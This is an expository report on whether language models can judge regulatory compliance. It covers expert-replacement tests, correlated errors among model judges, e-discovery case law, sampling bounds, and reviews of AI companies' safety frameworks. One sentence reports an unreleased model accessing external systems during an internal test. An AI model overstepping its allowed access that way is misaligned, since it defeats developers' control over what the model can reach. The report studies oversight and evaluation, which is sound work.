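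Marino and colleagues ran the test with 60 excerpts and three experts:

| Model | Experts it could replace | How often it was at least as close as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 3 | 91.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 3 | 85.0% |
| Grok 4 | 2 of 3 | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 79.4% |
| o3 mini | 0 of 3 | 75.6% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0 of 3 | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 3 | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 67.2% |
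| Gemma 3 | 0 of 3 | 67.2% |
| o3 | 0 of 3 | 65.6% |

This is better evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro than its kappa of 0.863, because it compares the model with individual experts.

When Marino and colleagues converted the grades into passes and fails, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 score of the ten models, 0.913, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.911, but it could not replace any of the experts. The likely reason is that the replacement test compared grades on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 where the experts answer 5 scores worse than they do, even though both grades pass the document. An office that only needs a pass or a fail should run the test on passes and fails, and Flash might then do much better.

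The result also depends on who the experts are. An expert who grades much more strictly than the others will often give scores far from theirs, so a model can easily beat that expert. One of the six annotators in AIReg-Bench graded this way, and only two of the six specialised in AI regulation. Calderon and colleagues warn that comparison with weak annotators can make a model look good, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree.

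### How a model that clears everything can pass

Suppose an office tests a model on 60 files, three of which breach the law, and its three experts judge every file correctly. The model marks all 60 compliant. It ties with each expert on 57 files and loses on three, so it is at least as close as the expert 95% of the time. With an allowance of 0.2, $t$ is about −5.3, so the model easily passes against all three experts even though it found none of the breaches.

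Something similar happened in one of the datasets used by Calderon and colleagues, in which people rated summaries of news articles and gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-v3, a small model from 2024, also gave mostly top scores. It passed the test on consistency, matching or beating the left-out person 87% of the time, even though its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose correcting for this by giving rare labels more weight. A compliance sample would still need enough real breaches for the weighted result to be informative, and the office should report separately how many breaches the model missed.

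The size and direction of an error don't affect the count either. Grading a dangerous system 5 when the experts gave it a 1 counts the same as grading a sound system 4 when they gave it a 5.

A model gets the best possible score by always giving the experts' majority answer, or their average on a numerical scale. A model that notices a sentence that all the experts overlooked therefore loses on that file. Experts do make such mistakes. Researchers who checked Saudi privacy policies found some in their own answers when they compared them with GPT-5's.

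*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer test by the same researchers and others, has this limitation too. It takes three people's labels for each item, replaces one person's with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after, repeating this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than a margin, by default a tenth of the gap between the people's alpha and 1. On AIReg-Bench, where alpha was 0.651, the margin would be about 0.035. The same experts don't have to grade every excerpt, so the test could use all 120.

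However, this margin grows as people disagree more, so a model can depart furthest from the experts where the legal standard is least clear. In simulations, even random answers could pass once the people's alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

They applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. None of the datasets concerned law. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure is probably too high, since trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. An office that chooses its prompt this way should test it on new files.

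One of the image datasets had known correct answers, which allowed a check of the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed most closely, with an alpha of 0.90. Replacing one person with a model there lowered alpha to 0.61 at best. Because results varied so much between tasks, a pass on AIReg-Bench is weak evidence about a model's work on contracts or privacy policies.

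### Why three models are not three reviewers

An office can even out leniency by taking the median of three lawyers' judgments. Doing the same with three models costs much less, but it works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini come from different companies, but on AIReg-Bench they agreed more with each other (kappa 0.92) than with the experts' median (0.775 for GPT-4o and 0.730 for Grok 3 mini). The comparison is approximate because Marino and colleagues don't specify how they weighted disagreements between models. Still, a gap this large very likely means that the two models depart from the experts in similar ways. Both graded 42.5% of the excerpts too high. Adding o3 mini as a third reviewer would not help, since it was even more lenient and had a kappa of 0.87 with GPT-4o.

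Shared errors reduce the value of each extra reviewer. If $n$ reviewers' errors have an average correlation of $\bar r$, a common approximation for the number of independent reviewers they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much models' errors overlap when they choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent reviewers. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model, but would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

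Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models in general. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent reviewers the group was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three best models, because the small models made more mistakes.

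*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the test closest to contract review. Nine models from seven families, most of them now superseded, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ContractNLI uses the same three answers for statements about contracts. The study took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, though people disagreed on many of the 1,000 items. Together, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent reviewers. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

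Even very different kinds of model can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the decision model Jev. The overlap was smaller in Demir's test on case citations, where another decision model, pplx-decider, repeated about half of Gemini's wrong citations. An office can measure the overlap for its own models on files that experts have already judged. Without that measurement, agreement between models is a weak reason to skip a lawyer's review, though disagreement is still a good reason to ask for one.

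### How courts came to accept software review

Before large language models existed, American courts had already faced the question of whether software could do some expert reviewers' work. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents, software uses those labels to rank or classify the rest, and people read only a small part of the collection.

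*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) tested many lawyers' assumption that reading every document was the safest method. It used data from a 2009 research competition in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that answered requests in a mock lawsuit. On five requests, two teams using technology-assisted review averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision while reading between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection. Grossman and Cormack concluded that the competition's own assessors, who were law students and professional reviewers, would have done worse had they read every document.

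People often disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite an earlier experiment in which three assessors judged the same documents. Any two of them agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of the two considered relevant.

The comparison with manual review probably favours the software somewhat. A senior lawyer had the final say on relevance, but considered only the documents on which a team appealed against the first assessment, and teams had no reason to appeal mistakes in their favour. One of the two teams was from Cormack's own university, Waterloo, and handled four of the five requests. The software also didn't replace human judgement on the documents that mattered most, because people had read every document that Waterloo handed over, and the software was mainly used to choose which documents they could skip.

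The first US court opinion to accept such software was Peck's *Opinion and Order* (2012) in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. The parties had already agreed to use the software but disagreed about how. Judge Andrew Peck approved this procedure:

- Senior lawyers for the defendant, MSL, would label a random sample of 2,399 emails and several thousand others found by keyword.
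- The software would learn from these labels, and the lawyers would check at least 500 more documents in each of seven rounds.
- They would then check a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had set aside as irrelevant.
- MSL would show the other side every document it had checked, including the irrelevant ones, except those protected by legal privilege.

MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at a cost of about $200,000. Peck refused to fix a number before seeing how many relevant documents would be left out. He required a method significantly better than the alternatives at much lower cost, but not a perfect one. Grossman and Cormack, in *Selected Court Citations*, quote the passage in which he cites their study for this comparison. Three years later, in Rio Tinto v. Vale, Peck wrote that courts would by then let a party use such software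 if it wished, and that they shouldn't hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review.

### Checking what the software set aside

The final sample in Da Silva Moore checks for errors that nobody would otherwise see. An office could likewise have experts judge a random sample of the files that a model has cleared.

If a share $p$ of the cleared files are faulty, the chance of finding no fault in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

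$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If experts check 300 cleared files and find no faults, the office can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all the cleared files are faulty. One fault among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%, and three faults would raise it to about 2.6%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the experts would have to check about 3,000 files without finding a fault.

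A low fault rate can still mean poor recall. Suppose a model cleared 10,000 files and correctly flagged 200 breaches. A fault rate of 1% would mean another 100 breaches among the cleared files, so the model's recall could be as low as 67%. If the lawyers in Da Silva Moore had found nothing relevant in their 2,399 discarded emails, the upper bound on the fault rate would have been about 0.12%. In a collection of three million, that could still be more than 3,000 relevant emails.

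The bound also assumes that the experts recognise every fault in the sample. If they notice only half, it doubles to about 2%.

Checking 300 compliance files may take much longer than checking 300 emails. The experts on AIReg-Bench spent about 20 minutes on each short excerpt, so 300 excerpts would take about 100 hours. The highest estimates for a full assessment under the EU AI Act are two and a half days and €7,500 per system. At those rates, assessing 300 systems would take 750 working days and cost €2.25 million. A regulator also may not have 300 files of the same kind.

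### Where compliance differs from litigation

US discovery rules require a reasonable inquiry and limit the effort to what the case is worth. A missing email may do little harm if other emails or witnesses establish the same fact. Peck left some employees' emails out of the first search partly because the other side could question those employees instead. By contrast, if a reviewer clears the file of a hiring system that unlawfully rejects applicants, the system keeps rejecting them, and finding a breach in another company's system does not help them.

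The procedure in Da Silva Moore also relied on an opponent who wanted to find mistakes and could inspect the documents that MSL had set aside. In a compliance review, the provider of a wrongly cleared system has no reason to complain, and the people affected by it usually don't see the file. A regulator would have to appoint someone else to challenge clearances and give them access to the files.

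The emails also existed before anyone trained the software on them, whereas providers can write their documentation after learning which model will review it, and adjust it until it passes. A sample represents only the files it was drawn from, so the office needs a new one if providers change how they write or a different kind of company starts submitting files.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a fault. In the 2009 competition, a senior lawyer defined relevance for each request and settled appeals. No court has yet ruled on what "sufficiently representative" data means under the AI Act, so a strict expert might find 30 faults in 300 files while a lenient one finds none in the same files. The sampling formula would give each expert a precise bound, but neither bound would account for their disagreement. Several experts should therefore judge at least part of the sample independently,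 and the office should report the fault rate under each reading of the law.

### Whether people catch the model's mistakes

Many offices would keep a lawyer in charge and have a model prepare the verdict. For them, the comparison that matters is whether the lawyer does better with the model than alone. One of the researchers behind a trial of AI-assisted legal work makes this argument in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*.

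*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned upper-year law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it answers, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The gains were large for writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints. Students who used Vincent AI introduced no more invented content than those who worked without AI.

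These results support using AI to produce legal work, even though both tools are now old. They don't show how well people check that work. Someone who drafts a letter with a model has to think about its content, whereas someone who receives a verdict of "compliant" can just agree with it.

The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that, in later research by Schwarcz, stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work. It suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as possible causes. This evidence is about revising text, so it doesn't show how often a lawyer would accept a wrong verdict from a model.

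No published trial seems to measure how often lawyers catch a model's wrong compliance verdicts, though this rate could greatly affect how much human review helps. Suppose a model wrongly clears 40 of 1,000 files and a lawyer rereads all 1,000. A lawyer who catches 80% of these mistakes leaves eight, while one who trusts the model and catches 25% leaves 30. The office pays for a complete human review in both cases but gets little benefit from it in the second.

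An office could run such a trial itself. It would need files that a group of experts had already judged, including some breaches that the model had missed and some compliant files that it had wrongly flagged. Half of the lawyers, chosen at random, would see the model's verdict and the other half would not. Comparing the missed violations and false alarms of both groups and of the model would show whether lawyers using the model do better than lawyers or the model alone. The lawyers shouldn't know which files contain planted errors, and the share of errors should be close to that in normal work, because people who expect many mistakes look harder for them.

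Deference to the model can also bias the random check of cleared files. An expert who knows that the model passed every file in the sample may read them less critically, and the 1% bound would then be too low. Mixing in some flagged files and hiding the model's verdicts until the expert has recorded a grade would prevent this, but grading each file from scratch takes the expert longer than confirming an existing verdict.

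## Model assessments of AI companies' safety documents

The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish or file documents about how they keep those models safe, partly because the law requires it. A regulator could use a language model to check these documents, but nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately models would do this. The closest evidence comes from experts who scored such documents by hand, and from models that did related but easier tasks, such as finding disclosures or comparing two policies.

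### What companies publish and file

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will manage severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Twelve companies published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) explains how two laws now rely on these frameworks. Under the EU AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic" risks can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. It must then send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. It is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published one document for both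 laws, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The frameworks are only one of several kinds of document:

| Document | Who reads it | What the reader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, the AI Office, Californian authorities | Whether the commitments meet the legal criteria, and whether the company keeps them |
| Model report under the EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Whether the company has assessed this model's risks properly and made them acceptable |
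| Transparency report under SB 53 | The public, Californian authorities | Whether it contains the required disclosures and fits the company's framework |
| Model card or system card, which describes a model, its tests and its limits | Customers, researchers, the public | Whether the tests support the company's claims about safety |
| Safety case | Whoever decides if training or release can go ahead | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion that the risk is acceptable |

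A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

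Most of these decisions depend on a standard that is open to interpretation. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A language model checking compliance could easily find this sentence, but deciding whether OpenAI had met the standard would require evidence about the safeguards and a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. The AI Act's requirement for "sufficiently representative" data poses the same difficulty. For now, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

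The reader also has to know which version of a framework applied when the company made a decision. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### How experts scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or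 100%.

One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
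| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal. Still, a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

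Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Moving one criterion of average weight from 50% to 75% raises the overall score by about 0.4 points, so three such changes would cancel Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. That lead also comes entirely from governance, which a different researcher scored. On the other three groups of criteria, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic 29%.

The results have other limits as a human baseline. The reviewers checked existing scores, so the procedure can't show how often two experts scoring the frameworks separately would have agreed. SaferAI had also helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the team had scored.

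A high score shows that a framework contains firm commitments, but they may still be badly designed. For example, a company could score well for defining a clear danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that dangerous models pass. Results differ on scorecards that count other evidence. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

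### Commitments too vague to break

SaferAI's team gave lower scores to discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than to firm promises. Two companies changed their frameworks during the study, which shows how much a few words can matter:

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI on contacting law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| xAI on outside testers | Committed to external tests of its safeguards | May show testers unredacted documents |
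| Google DeepMind on its safety cases | "Will be updated" through testing and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind on AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |

An investigator could check xAI's earlier commitment by comparing the time of an incident with the time of the call to the police. xAI later changed the wording so that it keeps the commitment whether or not it calls. A model that answered "no violation found" would therefore always be right, but its answer wouldn't show anything about xAI's conduct. It would be more useful to report that no conduct could violate the commitment, but most compliance tests don't include that as a possible answer.

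Other commitments depend on facts about competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a reader has to know what every rival model can do to tell whether it applies. Naver, a South Korean company, sets a three-month interval for its evaluations, which anyone with the dates could check. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they promise to evaluate their models.

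Companies can have good reasons for vague wording. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work for future models, and Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may suit a company that is still learning to manage its risks. But such frameworks are less useful for holding the company to account. A company can also be open about weakening a promise. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for their changes.

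Language models may be well suited to comparing two versions of a safety framework, because both texts are public and noticing that "will" has become "may" takes no inside knowledge. But no published study seems to measure how many weakened commitments a model would find, or how many harmless edits it would flag.

### Models that compared government policies

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) is the closest experiment, but it had models score how similar two policy documents are, not judge compliance. Its ten documents came mostly from governments and international bodies, and none came from an AI company. They included a US executive order, South Korea's AI law and the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute.

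Five open models compared the British agenda with each of the other nine documents in 15 categories, such as data quality, transparency and international cooperation. They scored the similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). GPT-5.2 had already extracted the relevant passages and sorted them into categories, so the experiment didn't test whether the five models could find those passages.

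Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs. On average, the models' scores differed from theirs by between 1 and 2 points. That is a poor result, because someone who answered 2 every time would have been off by only 1.1 points, going by the published human scores. The researchers differed from one another by about 0.8 points on average. Their agreement may be somewhat inflated, since all three worked from the same model-written summaries and comparisons.

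Semitsu and colleagues think the likely cause is that the models received no detailed scoring guide or worked examples. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the human scorers also had only a short label for each score. The categories may also overlap, and the models may have understood them differently. The five models included small ones such as Gemma 3 27B, so stronger models might do better.

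The result also depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of human rater. Semitsu and colleagues suggest combining several models, which would help only if the models make different errors. They conclude that the system should assist people by drafting summaries and pointing out possible differences for them to review.

SaferAI's assessment could provide a better test, because it has a checklist for every criterion and a written reason for each of its 780 scores. The test would need frameworks that SaferAI hasn't scored yet, since models may have seen the published scores in training. It should also compare scores on each criterion, because a model could give all twelve companies an overall score of 18% without reading their frameworks and be off by only six points on average.

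### Finding disclosures and scoring them

Models have done better at finding what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the energy it used in training or its policy on whistleblowers. Six of the companies, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't submit a report, so the researchers searched public sources themselves. They also built an agent with Anthropic's Claude 4 (2025) to search the same sources separately.

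For an average company, the agent found more information than the researchers on 13 of the 100 indicators and less on eight, so it improved their search but could not have replaced it without losing information. The agent did best on how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the facts are scattered over many web pages. It did worse on training data and computing power, probably because these require close reading of a few long documents. Checking a safety framework is more like reading a few long documents closely than searching many web pages.

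The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and it often took an expert to recognize them. Wan and colleagues therefore reviewed everything it found and had people do the scoring. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4% of them. If both awarded points at about the final average rate of 41%, this agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.78, close to the 0.76 among the experts who labelled privacy policies in OPP-115.

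Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, automated the scoring as well. Their system searches the web for documentation about an AI model, and three language models then vote on whether each required item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Items on safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score. Scoring 50 AI models cost less than $3 in total.

The low price would let a regulator repeat the exercise every week, but the accuracy of the votes is unknown because the paper doesn't compare them with human scores. xAI scores about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The two use different criteria and cover different xAI models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated scores are too generous. A transparency score means little without its list of criteria, because a developer that publishes detailed safety tests but keeps its training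 data secret could do well on one list and badly on the other.

### Short claims of compliance

A document can also mention a law without giving a reviewer anything to assess. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe uploads on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and demonstration apps. Only 1,394 cards referred to the EU AI Act in a relevant way. Two people sorted them by hand, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.91.

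Of the 1,394 cards, 1,128 contained a statement about compliance or about who is responsible for it. Among the 1,012 cards that describe models, 94% did. The statements are usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners claim that their model complies, and others tell users in the EU that the users are responsible for complying. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that the statements mostly concern who is responsible and seldom explain how anyone achieved compliance.

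If a card states that its model complies with the Act's copyright rules, a language model can confirm that the claim is there, and perhaps that the card links to a copyright policy. To check whether the claim is true, a reviewer would have to know what is in the training data, whether websites had opted out of having their content used, and whether the developer honored those opt-outs.

A reviewer could catch some wrong claims using only the text of the law. For example, one owner argued that the rules for general-purpose models didn't apply because training had used too little computing power. The Act's definition of these models sets no minimum for computing power. That threshold appears only in non-binding guidance from the European Commission.

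Repositories that don't mention the AI Act are just as hard to interpret. Their owners may meet the Act's requirements without naming it, or may fall outside its scope. A search for the words "AI Act" therefore can't show how many of these millions of repositories break the law.

Other users provide little scrutiny. The researchers found 15 discussions alleging a violation, but one user had opened ten of them, and others had reported that user for spam in three cases.

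### Evidence from outside the documents

Public documents are sometimes enough to reveal a broken promise. xAI had committed to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card. A language model that tracked release dates and publications could find such omissions, but only when the promised action is public.

Most commitments concern events inside the company. Checking them takes evidence that no framework contains, as some examples from the 2025 frameworks show:

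| Commitment | Evidence that the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Naver evaluates its models at set intervals | Dated records taken directly from the test systems |
| NVIDIA holds regular safety drills | Drill reports, and interviews with staff who took part |
| Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously | Interviews with current and former staff, and records of how managers handled reports |
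| OpenAI deploys highly capable models only after sufficiently minimising the risks | Independent tests of the model and its safeguards |

Privacy researchers could compare companies' policies with the cookies their websites set because anyone can visit a website. An AI company's unreleased models, test logs and security systems are not public, so an outsider needs the company's permission or a legal power to inspect them.

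Some companies have started to give such access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this access can test whether a safeguard works instead of relying on the company's description in a system card.

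Besides access, assessors need freedom to choose what they examine and to publish what they find. In SaferAI's assessment, all twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a yearly third-party review, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a required risk report existed without checking whether it was correct.

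Language models could also help with this evidence, for example by searching months of test logs for evaluations that a company skipped. Someone would first have to make sure the logs were complete, since a model can't detect a failed test that the company never recorded.

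## Proposals to use automated verdicts in AI regulation

In the EU, the company that makes a high-risk AI system usually decides for itself whether the system complies with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* defines this conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An automated verdict would therefore often replace a company's judgement of its own product, and only sometimes an independent expert's judgement.

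### Who decides today

| What needs to comply | Who decides whether it does | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| System for a listed use, such as hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| System for a listed biometric use, such as recognising emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an outside "notified body" | 2 December 2027 |
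| AI in a product that other EU law already sends for outside checks, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model | The provider at first, under the Commission's exclusive supervision | August 2025 |

The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the division of work, and the European Union's July 2026 amendment gives the dates for high-risk systems. All eight uses that AIReg-Bench covers belong in the first row, so SafeRoute's provider would assess it.

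Many systems will go unassessed for longer, because the new duties apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the uses in the first row, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The best argument for automated review in the EU may be that, if cheap and accurate, it could ease the shortage of capacity.

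The lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well, and to leave any comments for the next version.

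According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, one standard, on quality management, has applied since 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, so it is unlikely to specify how closely SafeRoute's data must match the city's roads. A standard that set a method for measuring how representative data is would help both human and automated reviewers.

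### Cheaper compliance and the timing of regulation

Regulating an AI risk early may impose heavy costs before anyone knows how serious the risk is, while waiting may allow preventable harm. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI progress eases this tradeoff because more capable AI also makes compliance cheaper. They say they are on opposite sides of the general debate over how strictly to regulate AI.

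They use the term "automated compliance" to mean AI systems performing compliance tasks with little or no human work. They expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, look for flaws in other models, and do much of the work of keeping hackers from stealing a model. Agents could also track changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures, file transparency reports, and write to regulators.

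Some compliance costs would remain. An agent can't guard the entrance to a data centre, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release. O’Keefe and Frazier also accept that regulation has costs beyond compliance work, such as the loss to consumers when a rule keeps a product off the market.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025) that compliance costs will fall so close to zero that they will no longer count as an objection to most new laws. He reviews the AI Act's duties and concludes that AI can partly or fully automate every one of them. He counts paperwork and the judgement that goes into it as compliance costs, but not the cost of changing a product or giving up a practice. He expects ambiguous rules, and rules that require people to consult one another, to be hard to automate.

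O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does. They also point out that a forecast that compliance will become nearly free doesn't help a legislature decide what to do in the meantime.

Most of Ohm's evidence concerns reading, summarising and writing, and a model can do all of these well without judging compliance reliably. Documents are also less useful as evidence when they are easy to write. When a thorough account of data checks took an engineer several weeks to write, its existence suggested that somebody had done the checks. If a model can write one in a minute, a reviewer also needs the test records.

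### Starting a law when a checker is good enough

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them, a condition they call an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. The law covers a model if the computing power used to train it cost more than $10 million and the model makes it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. "Much easier" means raising the chance of success by 50% or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with having only the internet.

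Companies would need to know whether the law covers their models, and today that takes expensive tests by human experts. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could do the following:

- decide whether the law covers a model, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives
- serve every regulated company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
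- produce a summary that a person can easily understand and review

The figures are placeholders that illustrate the idea. A price of $10,000 is a thousandth of the training cost at which the law begins to apply, so even a small developer could afford it. Existing laws often limit the burden by regulating only companies that spend heavily on computing power, whereas a trigger would cap the cost for every regulated company.

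The error limits would be much harder to meet than they look. A false negative here is a dangerous model that the system wrongly treats as outside the law. To show with 95% confidence that it makes this error at most 1% of the time, the system would have to classify about 300 dangerous models without a mistake. The same sampling bound applies to cleared files. There may never be 300 such models, and experts would have to test each one by hand to establish the right answer. If the system made no mistakes on 30 dangerous models, the Secretary could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 10% of such models.

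A 1% false positive rate could also be a problem if dangerous models are rare. If the law covered five of 1,000 models, the system would flag those five and about ten harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be harmless. The summary for human review would be very important in those cases.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could bring a law into force too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools that detect them. They also expect it to be difficult to define and measure how much money a tool saves. But they argue that a trigger would encourage developers to build such tools by giving them the prospect of a market.

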